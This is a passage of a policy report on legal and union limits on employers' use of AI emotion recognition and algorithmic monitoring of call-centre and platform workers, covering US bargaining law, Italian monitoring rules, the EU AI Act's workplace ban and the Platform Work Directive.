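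Some clauses give unions information or a place in discussions. According to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*, Microsoft must notify the union when AI affects the work of employees the union represents. In late 2025, members at Frontier Communications in California ratified a three-year contract with a structure for dealing with new AI tools. The union describes this as a seat at the table, which is most useful if the company cannot start using a tool until the discussion is finished. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a company agreement that sorts AI tools by how much they could harm workers, forbids AI to replace human decisions and has an ethics board oversee compliance.

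No call-centre agreement from 2025 or 2026 published in English appears to mention emotion analysis. The closest provisions are general clauses on monitoring, automated scores and AI, though more specific ones may well exist in other languages or in private contracts. Unions have noticed the issue. CWA's *Identifying and Addressing Workplace AI* (2026) gives software that supposedly reads emotions from speech as an example of a tool that may lack a scientific basis.

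Limits on monitoring compete with other demands in contract bargaining. About 9,000 AT&T workers in five southern states, including call-centre staff, are covered by a contract their union renegotiated in 2025. CWA District 6's *2025 Tentative Agreement Summary* (2025) lists pay rises of 15.29% over four years, cheaper healthcare options and paid leave after a miscarriage, but no gains on AI or monitoring. The contract may keep older monitoring rules, which a summary of changes would leave out. Members vote on the whole package, so a member who wanted to reject it over software scoring her calls would have had to vote against the pay rise too.

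### Enforcing a clause

American union contracts usually include a procedure for resolving disputes. An agent who thinks a manager has broken the contract files a grievance, which union and company representatives discuss at successively higher levels. If they cannot settle it, the union can usually take it to an arbitrator accepted by both sides, who hears the evidence and makes a binding decision. The agent does not have to pay a lawyer or face the company alone, but she depends on the union to think her case worth pursuing.

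The CWA reports that its members at the news site POLITICO won an arbitration case after managers introduced AI tools without following safeguards in the contract. A call-centre union whose contract requires notice of new software could make the same complaint. However, some contract promises are exempt from arbitration, such as a letter in the AT&T Mobility contract on transfers between AT&T companies, which expressly excludes it. A union that wins a clause on emotion scoring would need to check that it has not accepted a similar exclusion for that clause.

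Union contracts also make it safer for workers to complain. Speed Matters' *AT&T Mobility worker discusses impact of AI with White House staff* describes an AT&T worker, Ylonda Sherrod, who felt able to voice her concerns because union contracts forbid discipline without cause. Most American workers have no such protection. At the outsourcing company Concentrix, according to CWA's *The Price Workers Pay for Speaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, managers fired two workers who had spoken out about conditions in call centres. The union has filed charges with the federal labour board. If its account is right, the workers had a legal right to speak out, but no one could defend that right until after they were fired.

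### Strikes and the limits of software clauses

Some of the oldest protections came from a strike more than 25 years ago, when CWA members at Bell Atlantic, now Verizon, stopped work for 18 days over stress and insecurity linked to new technology. In *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology*, CWA credits the strike with winning protections against electronic surveillance and time off the phones.

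Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025. Members whose union had prepared to strike during its last negotiation were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause on automated management or surveillance. The same was true of members whose union had invited them to bargaining sessions. Both associations held after he controlled for sector, union and members' characteristics. They do not prove that strike preparations won the clauses, since a union organised well enough to strike probably negotiates better in general.

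Time off the phones may help agents as much as any rule about software. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece. The workers tended to trace their many complaints about new technology to wider causes, such as the company's culture and business model. A union that removed the emotion score but left the call targets in place would solve only a small part of their problem.

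Most call-centre workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) with Cornell and McMaster universities said that automated feedback tools made their stress worse, Ameenah Salaam reported in a statement to the US Senate for the union. Other AI tools did not have this effect. The union therefore has reason to bargain over each tool separately instead of opposing AI in general, and its members can tell it which tools help.

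### Germany and Norway

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares contact centres at two similar telecoms companies in different countries. In both, worker representatives protected employees' privacy and discretion when the companies used remote monitoring and software that plans staffing. Their power came from different sources, including co-determination rights, the enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation between employers and unions.

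The German agreement directly addressed the problem that British representatives describe. According to *Collective Voice Helps Ensure That AI Is Deployed Properly At Work*, managers had to consult the works council before acquiring new technology and outline the investments they planned over the next few years. A council that knows about a purchase two years ahead can object while the company is still choosing between products.

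Norwegian representatives have no German-style power to block monitoring, but the law requires employers to discuss monitoring measures with them as early as possible, have a good reason for the measures and avoid putting a disproportionate strain on staff. The comparison suggests that representatives can get good results without a formal veto if the regulator enforces the rules and the employer expects to deal with the union for decades. It is weaker evidence about an outsourcer that competes on price and loses half its staff in a year. Doellgast told Greco (2023) that legal rights are "crucial" and that countries can provide them in different ways.

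### Whether American employers have to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith with a recognised union over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board held that hidden cameras fall under this duty. It compared them with drug tests and lie detectors, which employers also use to investigate staff and which can lead to dismissal. Emotion scores that affect pay or discipline would very likely fall under it too, so an employer that introduced them without offering to bargain would risk breaking the law.

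The duty to bargain in good faith does not require the two sides to agree, and after a genuine deadlock the employer can generally impose its final offer. A union may also have given up its right to bargain over technology years earlier, in a clause on management's powers. Most contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so the union usually cannot use its main threat if the employer introduces software in the second year of a four-year contract.

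The CWA tells its local branches to demand bargaining before an employer starts using an AI tool, and distinguishes two kinds of demand. Decisional bargaining covers whether and how the employer will use the tool. Effects bargaining covers the consequences of using it, such as whether a low score can reduce a bonus. Which kind a union can insist on depends on the technology and on the union's existing contract.

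In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, the labour board's general counsel, who decided which cases to bring before it, announced in a memo that she would ask the board to extend the law. She wanted it to presume a violation where an employer's monitoring and automated management, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising or complaining with colleagues. An employer could answer by proving a business need that outweighed employees' rights and that narrower measures could not meet. It would still normally have to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information.

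The board had not adopted this proposal when William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The duty to bargain did not change, because it comes from the Act and the board's decisions. Workers without a union lost the most, because they have no right to bargain and the proposal would have given them a right to know what software their employer was using.

### Italy's rule on monitoring equipment

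Under Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, employers need an agreement with the company's union representatives to install equipment that can be used to monitor workers remotely. The equipment must also serve organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company property. If the two sides cannot agree, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for authorisation. The employer then has to justify the system to a public official, whereas an American employer could impose it after a deadlock.

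Since a reform in 2015, the rule has not applied to tools that employees use to do their work. A call centre might argue that its telephone software is such a tool. In a 2017 circular, the inspectorate accepted this for software that brings up the customer's file when a call arrives, but not for software that follows each agent's activity minute by minute. It saw no need that would justify authorising the second kind. Scoring the mood of every call would presumably be even harder to justify.

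Italy's highest court ruled in 2017 that workers' individual consent cannot replace the union agreement or the authorisation. An employer who installs cameras with only workers' signed consent commits an offence, even if every worker signed. The court reasoned that workers are the weaker party. Regulators make the same objection to consent under the GDPR, but the Italian rule gives the decision to a body that can refuse.

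### Who the agreements reach

Unions represented about 11% of American employees in 2024, and fewer than 6% of private-sector employees were members. In Britain, about 22% of employees were union members, but only about 12% in the private sector, where most call centres are.

In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 38% of union members reported at least one contract clause on automated management or surveillance. The most common clause, reported by 23%, requires the employer to notify workers, and 12% reported a right to correct data. About one in ten American employees is a union member, so only around 4% of employees both belong to a union and know of any such clause.

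The true figure could be higher, because 42% of the members did not know what their contract contained. If all of them had a clause, the share among union members would be 80%. But an agent who does not know that she can dispute a score is unlikely to dispute it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth published results by union, in which 34.8% of CWA members reported a clause, but this figure is based on only 56 people.

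About a quarter of all members surveyed understood how the tracking tools affected their jobs but felt they had no say over technology. Members with clauses in their union agreements more often felt they had a say, though Hertel-Fernandez cautions that this does not show the clauses were the cause.

Vendors' secrecy limits even a well-organised union. American employers generally have to give a union the information it needs to bargain, but in 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the power company Detroit Edison to withhold an aptitude test from a union that was challenging promotions. The company could also withhold individual scores unless the employees consented. It had offered to show the test to a psychologist of the union's choice. Similarly, an expert chosen by the union could check call-scoring software and keep its details confidential. But an employer can share a vendor's criteria and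 test results only if it has them. It has the most power to obtain them before it signs the purchase contract, which is another reason for unions to bargain early.

Disclosure can also be of little use when scoring software has many criteria. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses an OpenAI-based system to score staff on customer calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). An agent given the list would still need to know each item's weight to work out why her score had fallen.

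Employers can avoid a union agreement, like a works council's veto, by outsourcing the calls, so unions have also bargained over who does the work. Speed Matters' *CWA reaches tentative agreement with AT&T Southwest Mobility* reports AT&T's guarantee that CWA-represented staff in the region will continue to handle a share of customer calls, and the 2025 Frontier contract reduces outsourcing. Neither promise mentions software, but both keep calls in workplaces where the union can enforce its other clauses.

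Unions can instead negotiate with the contractor. Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre companies, faced accusations of trying to surveil people working at home, and later made an agreement with a federation of unions about its surveillance practices, according to OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026). Such an agreement can cover workers in countries where the company has no local union contract, but it has less force in a particular call centre, where an agent may have no union representative to help her use it.

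## The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has forbidden every employer in the EU to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also protects workers who have no union or works council to represent them. It applies even if staff have signed consent forms and their works council has agreed to the software.

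The ban entered the Act late. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal blog post, notes that the 2021 proposal did not include it and classed emotion recognition as high-risk only in policing and in migration, asylum and border control. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to prohibit nearly all emotion recognition, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The European Parliament added a workplace ban to its version in June 2023. The final law prohibits emotion recognition only at work and in education.

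### Who must obey the ban, and where

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. A vendor places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU, whether or not it charges. An employer that builds its own tool puts it into service. The ban therefore applies both to the company that sells a mood-tracking camera and to the employer that uses it.

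The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main aid to interpreting the article. The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The word "use" matters more now that general-purpose AI models can analyse video. A manager who uploads a meeting recording and asks which staff looked unhappy has used an emotion tool, even though the model's developer never sold one. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains that the Commission expects developers to limit such foreseeable uses through safeguards and instructions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary feature, such as a meeting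 transcriber. That doubt mainly concerns the vendor, because an employer who turns the feature on for staff is plainly using a system to infer emotions.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include video calls, shops, cars and building sites. The ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, because the imbalance of power already exists during recruitment. An employer in the EU therefore cannot use the kind of interview software that Imentiv AI offers.

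### What counts as inferring an emotion

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as AI for identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Recital 18 gives examples such as happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction. The European Commission does not treat the list as exhaustive, and a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude".

The prohibition mentions emotions but not intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers, for example, software that detects from an employee's face in meetings that she intends to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers such cases, and the law firm Freshfields understands the Commission to agree. The Chinese company's system would be banned on either reading, because it inferred emotions, which were then used to predict resignations.

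The ban covers inferring emotions but not detecting expressions, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile but may not use software to conclude that they are happy. This distinction fits the evidence on faces, since cameras can detect smiles far more reliably than anyone can infer happiness from them. It does less to protect workers from pressure, because an employer who paid agents a bonus for smiling often would be scoring emotional labour without inferring any emotion. EPIC also warned the Dutch authority that vendors could present a product as detecting expressions when it infers feelings.

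Recital 18 also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban therefore does not cover software that detects a driver's fatigue from his eyelids and yawns, but it would cover software that inferred boredom from the same yawns. The Act does not say whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission considers stress an emotion, because the guidelines rule out general monitoring of stress at work.

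### Why the ban covers typing rhythm but not typed words

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The European Commission nevertheless limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, based on Article 3(39), so that it covers the same kind of technology as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Recital 44, which gives the reasons for the ban, supports this interpretation by referring to inferences from biometric data. A court that read the article literally could still extend the ban to inferring emotions from written messages.

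Under the Act, biometric data come from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour, including gait, heartbeat, brain activity and the way someone presses keys. If a worker types "Fine, I'll do it" into a chat, the ban stops software from inferring that she is irritated from how hard and fast she hit the keys, but not from her words.

The GDPR's definition of biometric data is narrower, because it covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act leaves out this condition, and the Commission applies the Act's own definition. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the Court of Justice imported the GDPR's condition, a vendor could argue that the pitch and loudness of a voice do not identify anybody, and much emotion software would fall outside the ban. This argument is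 realistic, because the Hungarian authority did not classify Budapest Bank's voice data as biometric under the GDPR. But it would exclude most of what the ban covers, which is a good reason for a court to reject it.

### Why consent and works agreements make no difference

Recital 44 gives two main reasons for the ban. One is the weak science behind emotion recognition, which the recital describes in the same terms as the 2019 review of facial expressions. The other is the imbalance of power at work, which, combined with such intrusive software, could lead to unfavourable treatment. A worker's consent resolves neither concern, because it does not make the software more accurate and the imbalance of power is the reason to doubt that the consent was freely given.

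The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for consent. A 2026 amendment strengthens the case that the omission was deliberate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added to Article 5 a prohibition on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Legislators wrote consent into that prohibition but left the ban on emotion recognition unchanged. The amendment had other aims, so this does not prove what they thought about workers, but a court would find it hard to read an unwritten consent exception into the older ban.

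A works agreement cannot lift the ban either, but it can extend it. Article 2(11) allows member states to adopt laws that protect workers better, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do so. A union could therefore negotiate a ban on scoring chat messages for emotion, but it could not agree to let an employer score webcam images. A member state could prohibit the medical uses that the Act allows.

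Where employment law requires it, employers must consult workers or their representatives about systems that fall under the exceptions. The European Commission adds in a footnote that employers will also need consent under data protection law. This is hard to reconcile with regulators' view that employees can rarely consent freely, and the GDPR offers other legal bases. In any case, consent would be an extra condition on a permitted use and could not make a prohibited one lawful.

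### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. For example, an employer may provide software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but may not monitor staff for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify.

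An employer may measure stress or poor concentration where they create a specific danger, such as when workers operate dangerous machines or handle dangerous chemicals. The employer must show that no less intrusive method would work and must limit how long the monitoring lasts and whom it covers. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the particular use. The employer may not reuse the data to assess performance, the use that worried the workers Roemmich and colleagues interviewed.

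### Five systems under the ban

| System | What it infers | Evidence | Whom it analyses | Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam mood tracking | Emotion | Face | Workers | Prohibited |
| Scoring agents' tone for irritation | Emotion | Voice | Workers | Prohibited |
| Scoring callers for anger | Emotion | Voice | Customers | Not covered |
| Sentiment analysis of staff chat | Emotion | Words | Workers | Not covered |
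| Fatigue detection in pilots | Physical state | Face and eyes | Workers | Not covered |

A good purpose does not exempt webcam mood tracking from the ban. One of the European Commission's examples of a prohibited system is software that monitors the emotional tone of video calls to prevent conflict in teams that work partly from home.

Whether the ban covers tone scoring depends on what the software reports. MetLife's speedometer icon would fall outside the ban because talking too fast is not an emotion. So would the coffee cup, if the software really detected fatigue. The heart, a prompt for more empathy, is harder to classify. It would be prohibited if the software inferred from the agent's voice that she was cold, but not if it detected distress in the customer's voice. A vendor could therefore keep much of such a product in Europe by redesigning it.

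Budapest Bank could rank angry callers today without breaking Article 5, although it would still have to overcome the Hungarian authority's objections under the GDPR. However, callers' anger can also be used to score the agent who answered. The Commission allows supermarkets and banks to use cameras to look for suspicious customers only if they track no employees and have sufficient safeguards. Scoring agents this way seems contrary to the purpose of the condition on tracking employees, but Article 5 prohibits inferring a worker's own emotions, and this method infers only the customers'.

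The ban does not cover sentiment analysis of chat messages, even if the software attaches a label to each named employee, as Aware's investigation tool can. Nor does it cover fatigue detection, which does not infer an emotion and so never needs the safety exception. As a result, the guidelines' rule against reusing safety data for appraisals applies to a system that measures a machine operator's stress but not to one that measures a pilot's tiredness, and the pilot has to rely on the GDPR and employment law.

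### An allowance for training

The Commission's guidelines also permit call centres to use emotion recognition on agents, but only for the agents' own training. The results must not reach the people responsible for HR or affect an agent's assessment, promotion or employment relationship. Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception, and *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines widen what the Act allows.

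The allowance makes sense if the ban exists to protect workers from what employers might do with the results. An agent who practises difficult calls and sees her own scores gives her employer no power over her. The allowance makes less sense if the ban is a response to weak science, since she may learn to score well on a tool that misreads her. It is also hard to enforce, because she cannot check who sees the scores. Keeping them from HR matters less than the wider condition that they must not affect her assessment, since the line manager who writes her appraisal may not work in HR. An employer who relies on the allowance also takes a legal risk, because a court could follow the article and ignore the guidelines.

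### Too narrow or too broad

Critics can fairly say that the reasons for the ban apply equally to written messages, since inferences from them are also unreliable and the employer has the same power over the sender. One reply is that people can choose their words but have much less control over their voice or heartbeat. This supports stricter rules for biometric data, but it is a weak reason to leave chat out of the ban altogether, because someone who works remotely cannot do the job without typing. The EU has gone further for platform workers, as California has for employees generally.

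The ban's exclusion of customers is easier to defend. A bank cannot dismiss a caller or give her worse shifts, so the imbalance of power that justifies the ban is much weaker. But this defence does not apply when an agent's rating depends on how angry her callers sound.

Other critics object that the ban stops employers from helping people. Some workers in Corvite and colleagues' survey hoped that software would detect burnout early. Depression is a medical condition, so a court could find that detecting it is a "medical reason". Wolters Kluwer supports the Commission's narrow reading for offices because tracking wellbeing there is closely linked to tracking productivity. The software would also probably raise many false alarms, which is another reason for caution.

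The objection is strongest for a tool that reports only to the worker or to an occupational doctor, but workers may not need their employer to provide one. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI, which companies may sell if they meet certain requirements. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft classifies smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate as high-risk. A nurse could therefore buy a stress monitor with her own money.

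### Rules for what the ban leaves out

Emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk under the Act unless another prohibition applies. Its makers have to manage risks, document their systems, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems on the market before that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor could launch software that infers customers' emotions from their voices in November 2027 and keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. The exemption does not apply to prohibited systems.

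Since August 2026, anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition system has also had to tell the people exposed to it. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's transparency rules largely unchanged. Budapest Bank analysed callers' emotions without telling them, which a bank can no longer do.

Sentiment analysis of text is not emotion recognition under the Act, so this duty does not cover it. It can still be high-risk as software for monitoring and evaluating workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can qualify even when a manager makes the formal decision, if its output heavily influences how the employer evaluates workers. Once the duties apply, an employer who used chat scores in appraisals would have to inform the workers and their representatives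 beforehand. This rule requires only notice, so it would not let workers refuse. An employer who looked only at a team's average mood could argue that the software evaluates nobody and is not high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark, although they will not be binding.

### Fines and enforcement

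The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €700,000, slightly more than Budapest Bank was fined. The Omnibus extended this lower maximum to somewhat larger firms for most other breaches, but not for prohibited practices.

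National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, but the penalty rules took effect only in August 2025, six months after the ban itself. Public discussion still relies mainly on hypothetical cases and older law. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, illustrates the ban in *Prohibited practices* with the Commission's hypothetical call centre, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes its example of enforcement from the Budapest Bank case. An absence of fines would be poor evidence that employers comply, because some countries set up their authorities late. Workers can complain to these authorities, but call-centre agents may not know if their employer analyses recordings of their calls overnight.

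## The Platform Work Directive and the plan to extend it

The AI Act's ban doesn't stop employers from inferring workers' feelings from written messages. Couriers, ride-hailing drivers and others who work through digital platforms have stronger protection, at least in law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process data on these workers' emotions, whatever the source of the data. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

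### What Article 7 prohibits

Under the directive, a digital labour platform provides a service at a distance and at a customer's request by organising individuals' paid work, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making to do it. The definition covers platforms for food delivery, cleaning and online image tagging, a task that emotion software depends on. A bank's own call centre probably falls outside it, because the bank sells banking and organises its agents' work only as a means to that.

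Under Article 7, a platform may not process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or use other personal data to infer it. Its software may not label a courier irritated because he typed "Fine, I'll do it" to the dispatcher, or infer a driver's low mood from the rides the driver turns down. Reporting only team averages would not avoid the ban, because the software would have to score each person's messages first.

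The article also bars platforms from processing workers' private conversations and from using personal data to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. A platform would find it hard to defend a search rule like the one Mimecast suggested, which looks for negative messages about pay, even if the rule did not infer anyone's emotions.

These prohibitions apply from the start of recruitment and protect self-employed people as well as employees. If they protected only employees, a platform could avoid them by classifying its drivers as freelancers, as many platforms do.

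Unlike the AI Act, Article 7 has no exception for medical or safety reasons. This matters most for fatigue alarms, which the AI Act does not prohibit. Article 7 also prohibits inferring a worker's state of health, so a ride-hailing platform that wanted to detect drowsy drivers would have to argue that drowsiness is neither a psychological state nor a matter of health.

The ban covers only automated systems, so a manager may still read a courier's message and decide that he sounds angry. Like the AI Act's ban, it also lets a platform measure passengers' anger and mark the driver down for it. Customers' reviews are harder to classify. Read literally, "The driver was furious" is personal data on the driver's emotional state, so a platform that uses software to sort reviews could break the rule unintentionally.

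Data protection authorities enforce these provisions and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a large company, that is a little over half the AI Act's maximum. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators used such powers in August 2026 to fine Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

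### A rule about consent in place of a test

Article 7 bans the processing of emotional data unconditionally and does not mention consent, so a courier's agreement makes no difference. Recital 39 covers consent to the processing of workers' data in general, including data that platforms may lawfully collect, such as location. It says that consent in platform work "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because workers often cannot refuse or withdraw it without harming their relationship with the platform, and that platforms should therefore not rely on it. Recitals guide courts but are not binding by themselves, so a country could copy only the articles into its law and leave this point out.

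Under the GDPR's ordinary test, an authority examines the consent that a particular person gave. The recital instead bases a rule for all platform workers on the premise that they *often* cannot consent freely. Some couriers do choose freely, so the rule would be wrong as a claim about every individual. It can still be sensible when nobody can easily tell who chose freely, depending on how common free consent is.

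Suppose 1,000 couriers sign a consent form, and an authority examines each case and judges 90% of them correctly. If only 100 couriers consented freely, the authority would accept 90 of those consents and 90 of the 900 that were not free, so half of the consents it accepted would be invalid. If 700 had consented freely, it would accept 630 valid consents and 30 invalid ones, so about 5% would be invalid. A rule that rejects all consent would wrongly reject 100 free consents in the first case and 700 in the second. In practice, an authority examines hardly any cases, and a courier has to complain before it looks at his.

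Whether the rule should cover ordinary employees therefore depends partly on how often they can refuse. Legislators limited the recital to "the particular case of platform work", which an employer could cite as evidence that employees are different. This argument has some basis, because a platform can switch off a worker's account overnight, and a self-employed courier usually has no protection against dismissal and no works council. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. European employees with permanent contracts seldom lose their work so abruptly.

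According to Recital 6 of the directive, most people in platform work have another job or source of income. Many employees have only one employer and would lose their whole wage if dismissed. A courier with a second income may therefore be freer to refuse consent than a call-centre agent without one. The imbalance of power behind Recital 39 also exists in ordinary employment, so the recital's reasoning carries over to most employees, though probably with more exceptions.

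### Four countries on time

Unlike the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly throughout the EU, the Platform Work Directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Four of the 27 did so (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia), according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reports in the Hungarian article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consulting or published a work plan. Writing the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries, the same ones except Lithuania, and found eight that had not published a draft.

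Germany was one of the eight. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called on the federal government to present a bill. Late laws may also be weak, as unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska's EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026).

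Until Germany transposes the directive, a courier in Berlin cannot sue a private platform directly under Article 7, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If the platform scores his messages for anger, he has to rely on the GDPR, which has no specific rule on emotions. The Court of Justice can fine countries that transpose directives late, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

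### Parliament's request

The European Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws, but it can formally ask the Commission to do so. On 17 December 2025 its members voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask for a law on algorithmic management covering every worker. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) notes that computer programs monitor the performance of 26.5% of workers in the EU, while the Platform Work Directive's rules on such systems protect only platform workers.

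Recital K of the resolution also calls freely given consent "highly unlikely" where there is a clear imbalance, and concludes that consent should not be a lawful ground for automated monitoring or decision-making in employment. Workers could still consent to other things, such as appearing in the background of a film, the EDPB's example.

The members also recommended a ban on processing emotional data, which goes further than either existing law.

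| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Platform Work Directive, Article 7 | Parliament's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Workers, contractors and applicants | Platform workers and applicants, including the self-employed | All workers and applicants |
| Signals | Biometric data, on the Commission's reading | Any personal data | Any personal data |
| States | Emotions | Emotional or psychological states | Emotional, psychological or neurological states, and cognitive activity |
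| Exception for safety or medical reasons | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force across the EU | In force where countries have transposed it | A request to the Commission |

The recommendation would stop employers from scoring workers' office chat messages for sentiment, and it would also cover headsets that measure brain activity. But its wording is too broad. It would prohibit "collecting" or "storing" data on emotional and psychological states by any means, not only by automated systems. Read literally, it would stop a personnel manager from keeping a note that an employee had reported feeling depressed and asked for lighter duties. It also lists workers' biometric data without qualification, which would rule out a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door. The Commission could solve most of these problems by limiting the ban to automated systems, as the directive does.

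### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission replied on 10 March 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission repeated its general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, but made this depend on consulting employers and unions. It preferred to enforce and clarify existing rules, adding "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

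Any new rules would come through the planned Quality Jobs Act. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult employers' and workers' organisations twice before it proposes social legislation, first on whether to act and then on what to propose. The first consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 29 January 2026 and the second from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Algorithmic management was one of five subjects, along with health and safety, subcontracting, economic transitions and enforcement. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament, left open whether the Commission would propose new measures on all five.

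The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management and AI in its response to the January consultation. In a July statement, republished by the industrial union federation industriAll Europe, it called the Commission's plans "not ambitious enough" and argued that non-legislative measures would not bring the change workers needed. More guidance would add little on emotional data, because the Commission already has guidelines on the AI Act and they cannot extend the ban to text.

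Employers' federations have generally opposed new legislation, arguing that the GDPR and the AI Act already regulate these tools. The Parliament acknowledged part of this concern in its resolution, noting that 64% of small and medium-sized firms regard regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. It asked the Commission to assess how any proposal would affect these firms and to avoid overlapping rules.

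The objection is right about webcams and voice analysis, which the AI Act already covers, but not about written messages, because an employer can still argue under the GDPR that its interest in staff morale outweighs workers' privacy. A ban on emotional data would also create little paperwork. A small firm can comply by not buying the software, which is easier than carrying out the three-step test that Budapest Bank failed. Employers have a stronger case against the other duties the Parliament wants, such as written information for every affected worker and consultation on updates. These duties would affect many smaller firms. In an October 2026 survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management.

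Employers could also object that a ban without a safety exception would prevent useful monitoring of machine operators. Copying the AI Act's exception would meet this objection but would lead to arguments over what counts as safety.

The Commission had still not published the proposal on 1 December 2026, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to have it adopted early that month and to include a chapter on algorithmic management. It was not known whether the chapter would cover emotional data. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted that the Commission had not even confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments.

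The rally's organisers, EFBWW (the European federation of building workers' unions) and two allied federations, said they would judge the Act on whether it contained binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. A ban on emotional data has to compete with such demands in Brussels, much as clauses on monitoring compete with pay in union negotiations.

### The Digital Omnibus and workers' evidence

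While considering new protections, the Commission also proposed cutting back some of the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package's AI Act amendments are already law, but the Parliament was still discussing the GDPR changes in November 2026.

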